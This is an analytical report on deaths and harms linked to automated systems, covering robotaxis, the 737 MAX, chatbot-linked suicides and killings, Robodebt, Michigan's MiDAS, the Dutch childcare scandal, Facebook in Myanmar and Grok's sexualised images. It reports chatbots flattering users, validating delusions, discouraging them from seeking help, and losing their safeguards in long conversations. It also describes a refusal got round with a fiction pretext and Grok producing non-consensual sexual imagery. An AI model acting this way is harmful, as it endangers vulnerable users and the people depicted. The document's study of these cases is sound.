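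Cruise then failed to give regulators a full account of the dragging. California suspended its permits within weeks, and in 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The first collision would probably have happened even with a human driver. The harm added by automation was mainly the dragging, since few human drivers who knew they had just hit someone would have kept driving to find a place to pull over.

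Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs by far the largest US driverless service, with more than half a million rides a week. Its competitors are at an earlier stage. Techdirt's Bode reported in September 2026 that Amazon's Zoox had obtained a federal exemption from some vehicle standards, and that NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla's Cybercab in Austin met them.

Waymo publishes its crash rates together with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 percent fewer. In total, they had roughly 180 of these crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. They had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 instead of 58.

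Many drivers never report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent. The human rate also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites insurance data showing that its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than recent models with human drivers.

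*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an analysis from an insurance industry institute, gives Waymo a somewhat smaller advantage. It covers reports of 736 Level 4 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and classifies 22 percent of them as crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Many of the others were trivial bumps. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. This is consistent with a review of 71 police reports from the Phoenix area, described by Boing Boing (2025), in which officers found Waymo not at fault in 87 percent of the crashes. The institute's analysis still had to rely on Waymo for its mileage.

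These results all cover ordinary streets. Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in California in November 2025 and, before the latest pause in freeway service, used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 on November 5, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company said that nobody was hurt and no car crashed, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, warned in an interview with Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software,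 so older miles are weaker evidence about the cars now on the road.

### What the death record can show

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Level 4 crash in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe died after hitting a Waymo from behind. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). In all three crashes, a person outside the Waymo appears to have made the first mistake.

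In recent years about 1.2 to 1.3 people have died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. Over Waymo's distance, that gives:

271.3 million miles × 1.2 to 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles = 3.3 to 3.5 deaths

Human drivers would therefore have had three or four deaths over the same distance. At least two people died in crashes involving a Waymo before July 2026, but the difference could easily be luck. A fleet with a true average of 3.4 deaths over that distance would have two or fewer about a third of the time. With two deaths on record, Waymo would need to have driven roughly 500 million miles before a standard statistical test could rule out a death rate as high as the national average.

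The national average is also a poor comparison for Waymo. It includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all, and it counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. Waymo advises against using it, and does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles. The evidence that its cars are safer on city streets comes from injury crashes, which are far more common than fatal ones.

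### One fault in many cars

The average fatal crash on US roads kills about 1.1 people. A car holds only a few people and usually hits one other vehicle or one pedestrian, so even very bad driving software will rarely kill more than a handful of people in one crash. Human drivers also make mistakes independently, so a driver who falls asleep in Phoenix has no effect on drivers in Atlanta.

Cars that run the same software don't make mistakes independently. The three Waymos that entered the closure on Route 101 all made the same mistake in the same place on the same day. Earlier in the year, Waymo had recalled its whole fleet of nearly 4,000 cars over a similar fault (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights and asked remote staff for help at the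 same time, which blocked junctions across the city. None of these events killed anyone, but they show that one unusual condition can affect many cars at once.

A faulty software update could do the same without any unusual condition on the road. In December 2023 Tesla changed Autopilot in about two million US cars through a software download, as part of a safety recall. A serious bug could spread the same way. If an update disabled the brakes in 100,000 moving cars, and one in a thousand had an otherwise ordinary crash that killed one person, 100 people would die, twice the threshold in California's SB 53.

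Companies can reduce this risk by sending updates to a few cars first. That works less well against hackers who control the update system and can choose when the fault appears. In 2015 two security researchers took over a Jeep on a highway through its internet connection, with the driver's agreement, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. No known attack has used a fleet of cars as weapons, so this remains a hazard in the OECD's sense.

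### The Boeing 737 MAX

A design flaw in MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software on the Boeing 737 MAX, caused two airliner crashes that killed 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Boeing had added MCAS to make the plane handle more like earlier 737s.

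MCAS pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. The pilots could raise the nose with a switch, but about five seconds after they let go, MCAS could push it down again. The Lion Air crew raised the nose more than 20 times before they lost control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. After the second crash, regulators grounded the whole fleet, and Boeing rewrote the program to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they indicated a problem.

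The OECD definition of artificial intelligence allows human-written rules, and MCAS turned input from a sensor into a decision that moved the plane. Few people would call MCAS artificial intelligence, because it had learned nothing from data and its rules could fit on a page. But Knight Capital's Power Peg was also a short set of rules that kept acting after it should have stopped, so a definition that includes Power Peg would need a reason other than simplicity to exclude MCAS.

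One possible reason is that MCAS was a control mechanism, closer to a thermostat than to a program that makes decisions. The OECD's wording does not settle whether it counts. Including the 737 MAX adds 346 deaths, more than three times the highest count for Tesla, so it is best to list it as a borderline case and give totals with and without it. If it is included, the deadliest single event involving an automated vehicle is the Lion Air crash of 2018; otherwise, the deadliest are car crashes that killed about three people each.

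## Which deaths have been linked to chatbots?

Court filings and press reports since 2023 link nearly 20 suicides and about as many killings to chatbot use. The deadliest case is the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which the attacker killed eight people. In some chat logs, a chatbot encourages a suicidal person or agrees with a delusion. Nobody has established how many of these deaths would have happened without the chatbots.

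Most of these cases belong under disputed involvement, because the companies deny that their products caused the deaths. Suicides don't fit under direct action, because the person who dies makes a decision. Cases in which an attacker asked a chatbot for advice and used it belong under assistance.

### Suicides

The first widely reported case was a Belgian man in his thirties who died in March 2023 after talking for six weeks with a chatbot called Eliza on the app Chai. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. In logs his widow gave to the press, the chatbot reportedly encouraged his belief that he could give up his life in exchange for AI saving the planet. Chai's founder acknowledged the death, and the company added a supportive message below discussions of risky topics.

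Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. He had grown attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented or famous characters. The chatbot was modelled on a television character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Her complaint includes screenshots in which the chatbot asked him whether he had been considering suicide. When he wrote that he feared a painful death, its reply appeared to normalise or even encourage the idea, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument so early in the case.

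Adam Raine, 16, died in April 2025 after about seven months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' complaint alleges that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods, offered to draft a note and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but nobody intervened. OpenAI replied that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT and had misused it. According to AEI, a US think tank, the company says ChatGPT refused many of his requests and, more than 100 times, directed him to crisis lines or people he trusted. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one reply and undermine that advice in the next.

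On November 6, 2025, two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI, which Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) lists by name. The plaintiffs in all seven blame GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. BOOM's *The AI Chatbot Death Toll Is Mounting* reports that four of the suits concern suicides and three concern psychological breakdowns in people who survived. In one suit, the family of a 23-year-old Texas man alleges that ChatGPT did not give him a crisis number until he had talked for more than four hours about having a gun, according to Morgan & Morgan's *AI Chatbot Lawsuits*, a law firm's guide.

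Several more families sued in 2026. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, first used ChatGPT for technical problems. According to the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers*, her mother alleges that it later criticised crisis hotlines and validated Carrier's thoughts of self-harm, and that Carrier's messages never triggered a human review. In Lebanon, 15-year-old Mathias Habib first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported his parents' allegations that it acted as a philosophy mentor, raised existential ideas unprompted and romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers. On the day he died, in April 2026, it allegedly helped him schedule posts to appear after his death.

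Google faces a similar suit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, 36, in October 2025. His father alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, convinced his son that he was on a secret mission to free his sentient AI wife. Google has said that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

A few deaths followed from ordinary bad advice. A 31-year-old woman in Seattle died of an epileptic seizure in February 2026 after ChatGPT gave her a plan to reduce her medication, according to her parents' lawsuit. She had no wish to die, so her case doesn't involve the uncertainty about intent that complicates the suicide cases.

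### Killings

On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former marketing executive, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at her home in Connecticut. He believed that she was spying on him and trying to poison him. ChatGPT told him that his fears were justified and that a restaurant receipt contained hidden symbols linking her to a demon. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was training ChatGPT to respond better to signs of distress. Adams's family has accused the company of withholding some of the chat logs. Feedbagel's *Character.AI and Google Settle Lawsuits Over Teen Suicide and Self-Harm* summarises the dispute.

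Soelberg's delusions may have begun without ChatGPT, but months of its agreement could still have strengthened them. The logs can help show this if they record how his beliefs changed over time.

In other cases, attackers asked chatbots for information. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025 after asking ChatGPT about weapons and timing. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI, which answered that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In Wales, an 18-year-old who killed his mother in October 2025 had first asked DeepSeek's chatbot for advice. It refused until he said he was writing a book. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a school stabbing in Finland that injured three pupils. The attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to plan it.

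Months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the attacker described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the chats, staff reviewed them, and the company banned the account. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to tell the police. OpenAI decided against it because it saw no credible and imminent threat. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that filed the victims' complaints, alleges that the company knew of the danger eight months before the shooting. OpenAI later changed its rules on when to contact the police.

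The eight deaths at Tumbler Ridge are the most in any single event linked to a chatbot, but the link is unusual because the dispute is about OpenAI's failure to warn the police more than about ChatGPT's replies. If the attacker had written the same things in a paper diary, nobody would have had a chance to raise the alarm. The case is therefore better evidence of a missed chance to intervene than of harm that ChatGPT added.

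### The lawsuits and their outcomes

By December 1, 2026, a San Francisco judge was coordinating 33 lawsuits against OpenAI, Focal News reported. Some were filed by people who survived. At least a dozen known suits against the company, some of them in other courts, concern a death. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight other US states sued it on October 14. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products are safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

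The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the trend in deaths. AEI points out that many law firms now advertise for clients in this area. A family that reads about one case is also more likely to look through a dead relative's chats.

No court is yet reported to have held a chatbot company liable for a death. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders back, agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The five suits concerned children who had died or suffered psychological harm. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability.

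Two legal questions matter most for the remaining cases. One is whether Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, also covers text that a chatbot writes. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected that defence. The other is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would exempt it from the strict rules on defective products. A ruling on either question would settle who can be held responsible, but not whether a conversation caused a death.

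Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Investors had once valued the company at $1 billion, but it reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for rights to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval.

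The lawsuits were only one cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs, potential legal liabilities and attention from regulators. Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company was still losing a great deal of money on its product. It had also barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in late 2025.

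### How a chatbot might contribute

The complaints describe three main mechanisms. A chatbot may agree with whatever the user believes, its safeguards may weaken during a long conversation, and it may discourage the user from turning to other people.

Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree too readily "sycophancy". Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did, even when the user described deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were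 right in a quarrel and less willing to resolve it. They also trusted the sycophantic model more.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with scripted conversations in which an imaginary user becomes steadily more deluded. Each model went through 16 scripts of 12 messages each, for a total of 128 conversations. The models tended to go along with the delusion, and they offered a safety message in only about a third of the places that called for one. In 51 conversations they never offered one. They did worse when the user only hinted at a dangerous plan instead of stating it. Because no real person read the replies, the study can't show whether they would have made anyone more deluded.

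In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a crisis line at first, then give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so hundreds of intimate or hopeless messages can outweigh its training.

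In a 2026 study, Jared Moore and colleagues examined the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained more than 390,000 messages. Conversations in which the chatbot declared romantic interest or described itself as sentient were much longer than others, but it is unclear whether such messages keep people talking or are just more likely to appear in long conversations. The participants had come forward because they felt harmed, so the study can't show how common such conversations are.

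The claim that chatbots steer people away from help rests mostly on excerpts that plaintiffs' lawyers chose. Related experiments have tested whether chatbots recognise danger at all. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), Ryan McBain and colleagues had 13 clinicians rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered the questions in the highest risk category. In the category just below it, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78 percent of the time, Claude 69 percent and Gemini 20 percent. Giving fewer direct answers isn't always safer, because Gemini also declined to answer some harmless questions about statistics.

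In another 2025 study, Moore and colleagues gave chatbots and 16 human therapists short statements that a client with suicidal thoughts, delusions or another serious condition might make. The therapists responded appropriately 93 percent of the time, compared with roughly 80 percent for the better general-purpose models.

Newer models may do better. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated version of GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91 percent of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. The tests were OpenAI's own, and it deliberately chose difficult cases. Most of the deaths in the lawsuits involved older models, so these deaths are weak evidence about the risk from current ones.

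### How many deaths would happen anyway

In the same October 2025 announcement, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Feedbagel gives the number of weekly users at the time as more than 800 million. That makes about 1.2 million people a week:

800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million

If the share has stayed the same, a billion weekly users would give 1.5 million. The estimate depends on software that detects rare conversations, and OpenAI warned that the figure could change as the method improved. The share is not obviously higher than one would expect. In US government surveys, more than 1 percent of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. People bring such thoughts to ChatGPT, as they do to search engines and friends, and the estimate can't show how many had them before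 they used it.

About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. Among a billion chatbot users, that rate gives:

1 billion × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000 deaths a year

That is about 1,700 a week with no influence from AI. The true figure depends on the users' age, sex and country. If only 2 percent of those 90,000 people had talked to a chatbot about their despair, 1,800 families a year could find conversations like the ones in the lawsuits. The public record contains fewer than 20 suicides in almost four years, so it is a tiny and unrepresentative sample. Atherton similarly warns that clusters of chatbot cases in the AI Incident Database partly reflect which older reports its editors had time to process.

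The base rate does not show that chatbots are harmless. If they raised the risk of suicide among a billion users by 1 percent, they would cause 900 deaths a year, many times the total in this section, and if they lowered it by 1 percent, they would prevent as many. National statistics would not reveal either effect, because suicides varied by more than that from year to year even before ChatGPT existed. In the US, they fell by about 3 percent in 2020 and rose by almost 5 percent in 2021.

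The same numbers make it hard to intervene. Even if all 1,700 people who die in a week were among the 1.5 million whose conversations show signs of planning, fewer than one in 800 people in that group would die that week. Calling the police on everyone in the group would send them to hundreds of people who were not about to die for each one who was, and some of those people would stop confiding in anyone. Showing a crisis number does far less harm, so it makes sense to do it much more readily.

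### Telling the cases apart

A full log can help classify a single death. The case for causation is stronger if the chatbot raised the idea of suicide first, supplied something the person could not easily have found elsewhere, or talked them out of asking for help. According to the Raine complaint, Adam wrote that he wanted his family to notice what he was planning, and ChatGPT urged him to keep it between the two of them. A different reply might have brought help. A death looks more coincidental if the person had already made a plan and used the chatbot mostly for homework. Lawyers on either side can pick messages that support their case, so someone independent would need to read the whole log.

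Even with a complete chat log, researchers can't tell whether a user would have died without the chatbot. To estimate this, they could match users who died with users who had expressed the same level of distress and survived, then check whether the chatbots had replied differently. This would require OpenAI or another company to link its logs to death records, which raises serious privacy problems. Companies could also randomly assign different safety responses and measure how many people contact a crisis line, which is common enough to study this way even though deaths are too rare for most such trials.

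Sudden product changes offer another way to test whether chatbots cause suicide attempts. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and Character.AI stopped teenagers from having open-ended chats within a few weeks. If either chatbot had been causing many attempts, hospital visits for self-harm might have fallen afterwards among its heaviest users. But users could move to another chatbot the same day, and some may have been distressed by losing the old one.

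Deaths that a chatbot prevented are the hardest to find, because they don't lead to lawsuits. The best evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built for mental health treatment. In a 2025 trial, Michael Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot for four weeks or to wait. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent in those who used it, much more than in those who waited. But staff monitored the conversations for safety, and the trial excluded people who were actively suicidal, so its results don't carry over to a teenager using ChatGPT unsupervised.

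Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and published the results in 2024. Thirty of them, or 3 percent, said, without being asked directly, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and it could not include anyone who had died. The lawsuits have the opposite bias because they were filed over a death or an injury.

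## Which harms built up across many people without a single disaster?

The harms that affected the most people since 2010 may be ones that built up slowly. Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed money from about 433,000 people between 2015 and 2019. Benefits systems in the Netherlands and Michigan wrongly treated tens of thousands of people as cheats. Facebook's ranking system may have contributed to the violence that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya out of Myanmar, though nobody can say how much. Harm built up much faster in early 2026, when people used the chatbot Grok to make an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days.

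### Robodebt

Australians on welfare reported their income every two weeks, and each payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided the total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year, so she seems to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she had no income:

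correct benefit on the averaged income = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

supposed debt = 13 × (500 − 50) = A$5,850

Averaging income works only for people whose income hardly changes. For others, it can show a debt when they owe nothing. An expert who advised the later public inquiry explained on the Austaxpolicy blog that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

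Recipients then had to explain the difference. If they didn't, the government recorded a debt and could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. The inquiry found that one phase of the scheme involved "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

The best figures come from the federal judge who approved the final settlement. According to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people. The average claim was roughly A$4,100 and the average recovery was A$2,000. The settlement has a category for people whose correctly calculated debts were at least as large as what they had paid, so some of these people had received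 too much in benefits. The harm from averaging is therefore somewhat smaller than the total claimed.

The government settled a class action over Robodebt for about A$112 million in 2021. The inquiry later uncovered documents suggesting that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of this as compensation, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had introduced Robodebt as part of a package that they expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

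Beach wrote of many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the second settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death. There is no reliable count of these deaths. Government figures show that 2,030 people died between July 2016 and October 2018 after receiving a first letter, but letters went to hundreds of thousands of people, and many of these deaths would have happened anyway.

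### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake two years earlier and also accused workers of fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began operating in October 2013. Among other checks, it averaged a worker's earnings over a whole quarter and compared the result with the weeks in which the worker had claimed benefits. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost their job appeared to have earned $500 every week of that quarter.

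MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. One question was whether they had deliberately given false information. If the person did not answer within about ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

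The agency's first review covered 22,427 of these automated findings, and it overturned 93 percent of them. A later and larger review found that 85 percent of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part:

40,195 × 0.85 + 22,589 × 0.44 ≈ 44,000 wrong findings

The lower rate suggests that staff caught some mistakes, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even with staff involved, the system was wrong almost half the time. Michigan repaid about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to a further $20 million settlement.

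### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case involved machine learning, but much of the damage came from older and simpler rules. The Dutch tax office pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance. From about 2005 to 2019 it wrongly stopped these payments or demanded them back from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had made only small mistakes. It could reclaim a whole year's benefit because a signature was missing or because the parents hadn't paid all of their own share.

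The Dutch tax office's demands for repayment of childcare benefits hit poor families hardest. Under the rates in Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a low-income family could get back 96 percent of its childcare costs, and a high-income family a third. If each had costs of €10,000 and lost the whole benefit over a missing signature, the first would owe €9,600 and the second about €3,300. If a parent labelled as a fraudster had to repay more than €3,000, the tax office also assumed intent or gross negligence, without checking, and refused to let them pay in instalments.

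In 2013 the tax office added a risk classification model trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model scored each new application on several dozen risk factors. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. One factor was citizenship, and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. The Dutch data protection authority judged this discriminatory in July 2020, and the tax office stopped using the model that month.

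According to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, officials who reviewed the selected cases saw only a citizen number and were not told why the model had chosen each case. This made it harder for them to single out foreigners, but it also kept them from noticing that the model did. Amnesty International reported that payments stopped as soon as the model selected someone, but the government said that existing recipients who had asked for a change kept their old payment during the check.

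It is unclear how many of the victims the model selected. Some lost their benefits years before it existed, and officials also chose groups to investigate by hand. For example, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

By the end of 2025 the Dutch government had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion on redress, of which only about €1.7 billion was direct compensation under the two main schemes, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). A quick first check wrongly rejected 14,805 parents whom a fuller review later recognised. Courts set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines, and it missed 14,083.

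### Children taken into care

The most serious claim about the Dutch scandal is that it caused families to lose their children. *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), the report of the independent Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, gives two counts. The statistics office CBS estimated that 2,090 children of victims were forcibly taken into care between January 2015 and June 2022. The justice ministry counted 3,532 children for whom a judge had authorised removal, but it had no removal dates, so some of the children may have left home before the tax office harmed their parents. Neither count includes removals that parents formally agreed to, sometimes under pressure.

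The committee formally interviewed 35 children and 64 parents and studied case files. It concluded that in almost all the families it spoke to, the debts had damaged family life so badly that a child was eventually removed. It thought most of these removals could have been avoided if someone had dealt with the money problems earlier.

By contrast, CBS's *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022) found no evidence that the scandal increased victims' risk of contact with child protection. It compared just under 5,000 victims with similar families who had also received childcare benefits. The victims had more contact with child protection than other families even before the tax office wronged them, partly because more of them were single parents or had low incomes.

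The two findings are compatible. Interviews with families who lost a child can show how debt contributed, but not whether such families lost children more often than they otherwise would have. The CBS study could miss a small effect. Suppose 4 percent of 5,000 families, or 200, would have had a child-protection order anyway. If the scandal added 25, chance alone could explain an increase of that size, yet the same rate among all 43,753 recognised victims would mean about 220 more families. CBS also didn't know how much each family had to repay, so a large effect on those with €50,000 debts could be hidden by an average that includes debts of €1,500. The scandal probably led to some families losing their children, but the full 2,090 or 3,532 shouldn't be counted as its victims.

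### Facebook and the Rohingya

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission called an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative.

Facebook was the main way to get online for most people in Myanmar, and posts describing the Rohingya as vermin or invaders had circulated on it for years. In its 2018 report, the UN mission called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. Early in 2015, Facebook had only two reviewers who could read Burmese. The mission did not measure the effect of Facebook's software, and called for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence.

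Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) went further, arguing that Facebook's ranking system substantially contributed to the atrocities. The system uses machine-learning models to predict which posts a user will click on, share or comment on, and puts those posts higher in the feed. Amnesty argued that anger attracts such reactions, so the system spread hatred more widely than the people writing it could have done alone. Its evidence included a 2020 internal Facebook document about a video of Ashin Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Muslim speeches. About 70 percent of the video's views came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had been watching something else. This is good evidence that the software promoted such material, but it dates from three years after the worst violence.

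Meta, then called Facebook, admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. It removed the accounts of army leaders, hired more Burmese speakers and later gave data to UN investigators. It told Amnesty International that it could not discuss the period before the 2017 violence because of lawsuits, and said it supported efforts to hold the army accountable.

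To measure how much the ranking system contributed, researchers would need to know what people would have seen without it and how many would then have acted differently. The UN mission regretted that Facebook could not provide figures for hate speech in Myanmar. Soldiers also acted on orders, and the army ran its own covert propaganda pages. Myanmar had driven out about 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, before Facebook existed.

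Such estimates are sometimes possible for other media. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 10 percent of participation in the 1994 Rwandan genocide to a radio station, by comparing villages that had good reception with villages where hills blocked the signal. Facebook's ranking doesn't allow a similar comparison, because it applied to every user in Myanmar. Comparing places with and without Facebook would measure the effect of the whole platform, including posts people would have found without the ranking.

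During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some volunteers' Facebook feeds to newest-first order for three months. The volunteers saw less uncivil content but more from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes hardly changed. Results from a stable democracy are a poor guide to Facebook's effect in a country on the edge of mass violence, so Myanmar belongs under disputed involvement, without a percentage.

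### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users found they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or transparent clothes. Grok edited the picture and posted the result publicly under the original, where the woman and her followers could see it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted from December 29 to January 8. About 65 percent of the sample was sexualised, which suggests that Grok posted roughly 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

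Both totals count images rather than victims, and the same person may appear in dozens of them. The campaign group also counted pictures of people in swimwear and didn't look at the users' requests, so it couldn't tell which images showed real people who had not consented. With such a large sample, the definition of "sexualised" affects the total far more than sampling error does. These images are a case of assistance, since a person asked for each one, but making one took only a sentence, a few seconds and no photo-editing skill.

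Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12, 2026. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images, and the European Commission began formal proceedings against X on January 26. X first let only paying users request images in public replies. On January 14 it said it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and it still produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts.

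### How small wrongs add up

Most of these harms began with a small mistake or abuse that software repeated at almost no extra cost. Before Robodebt, Australian officials checked about 20,000 people a year for mismatched income. By late 2016, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. One mistake could affect everyone whose income varied.

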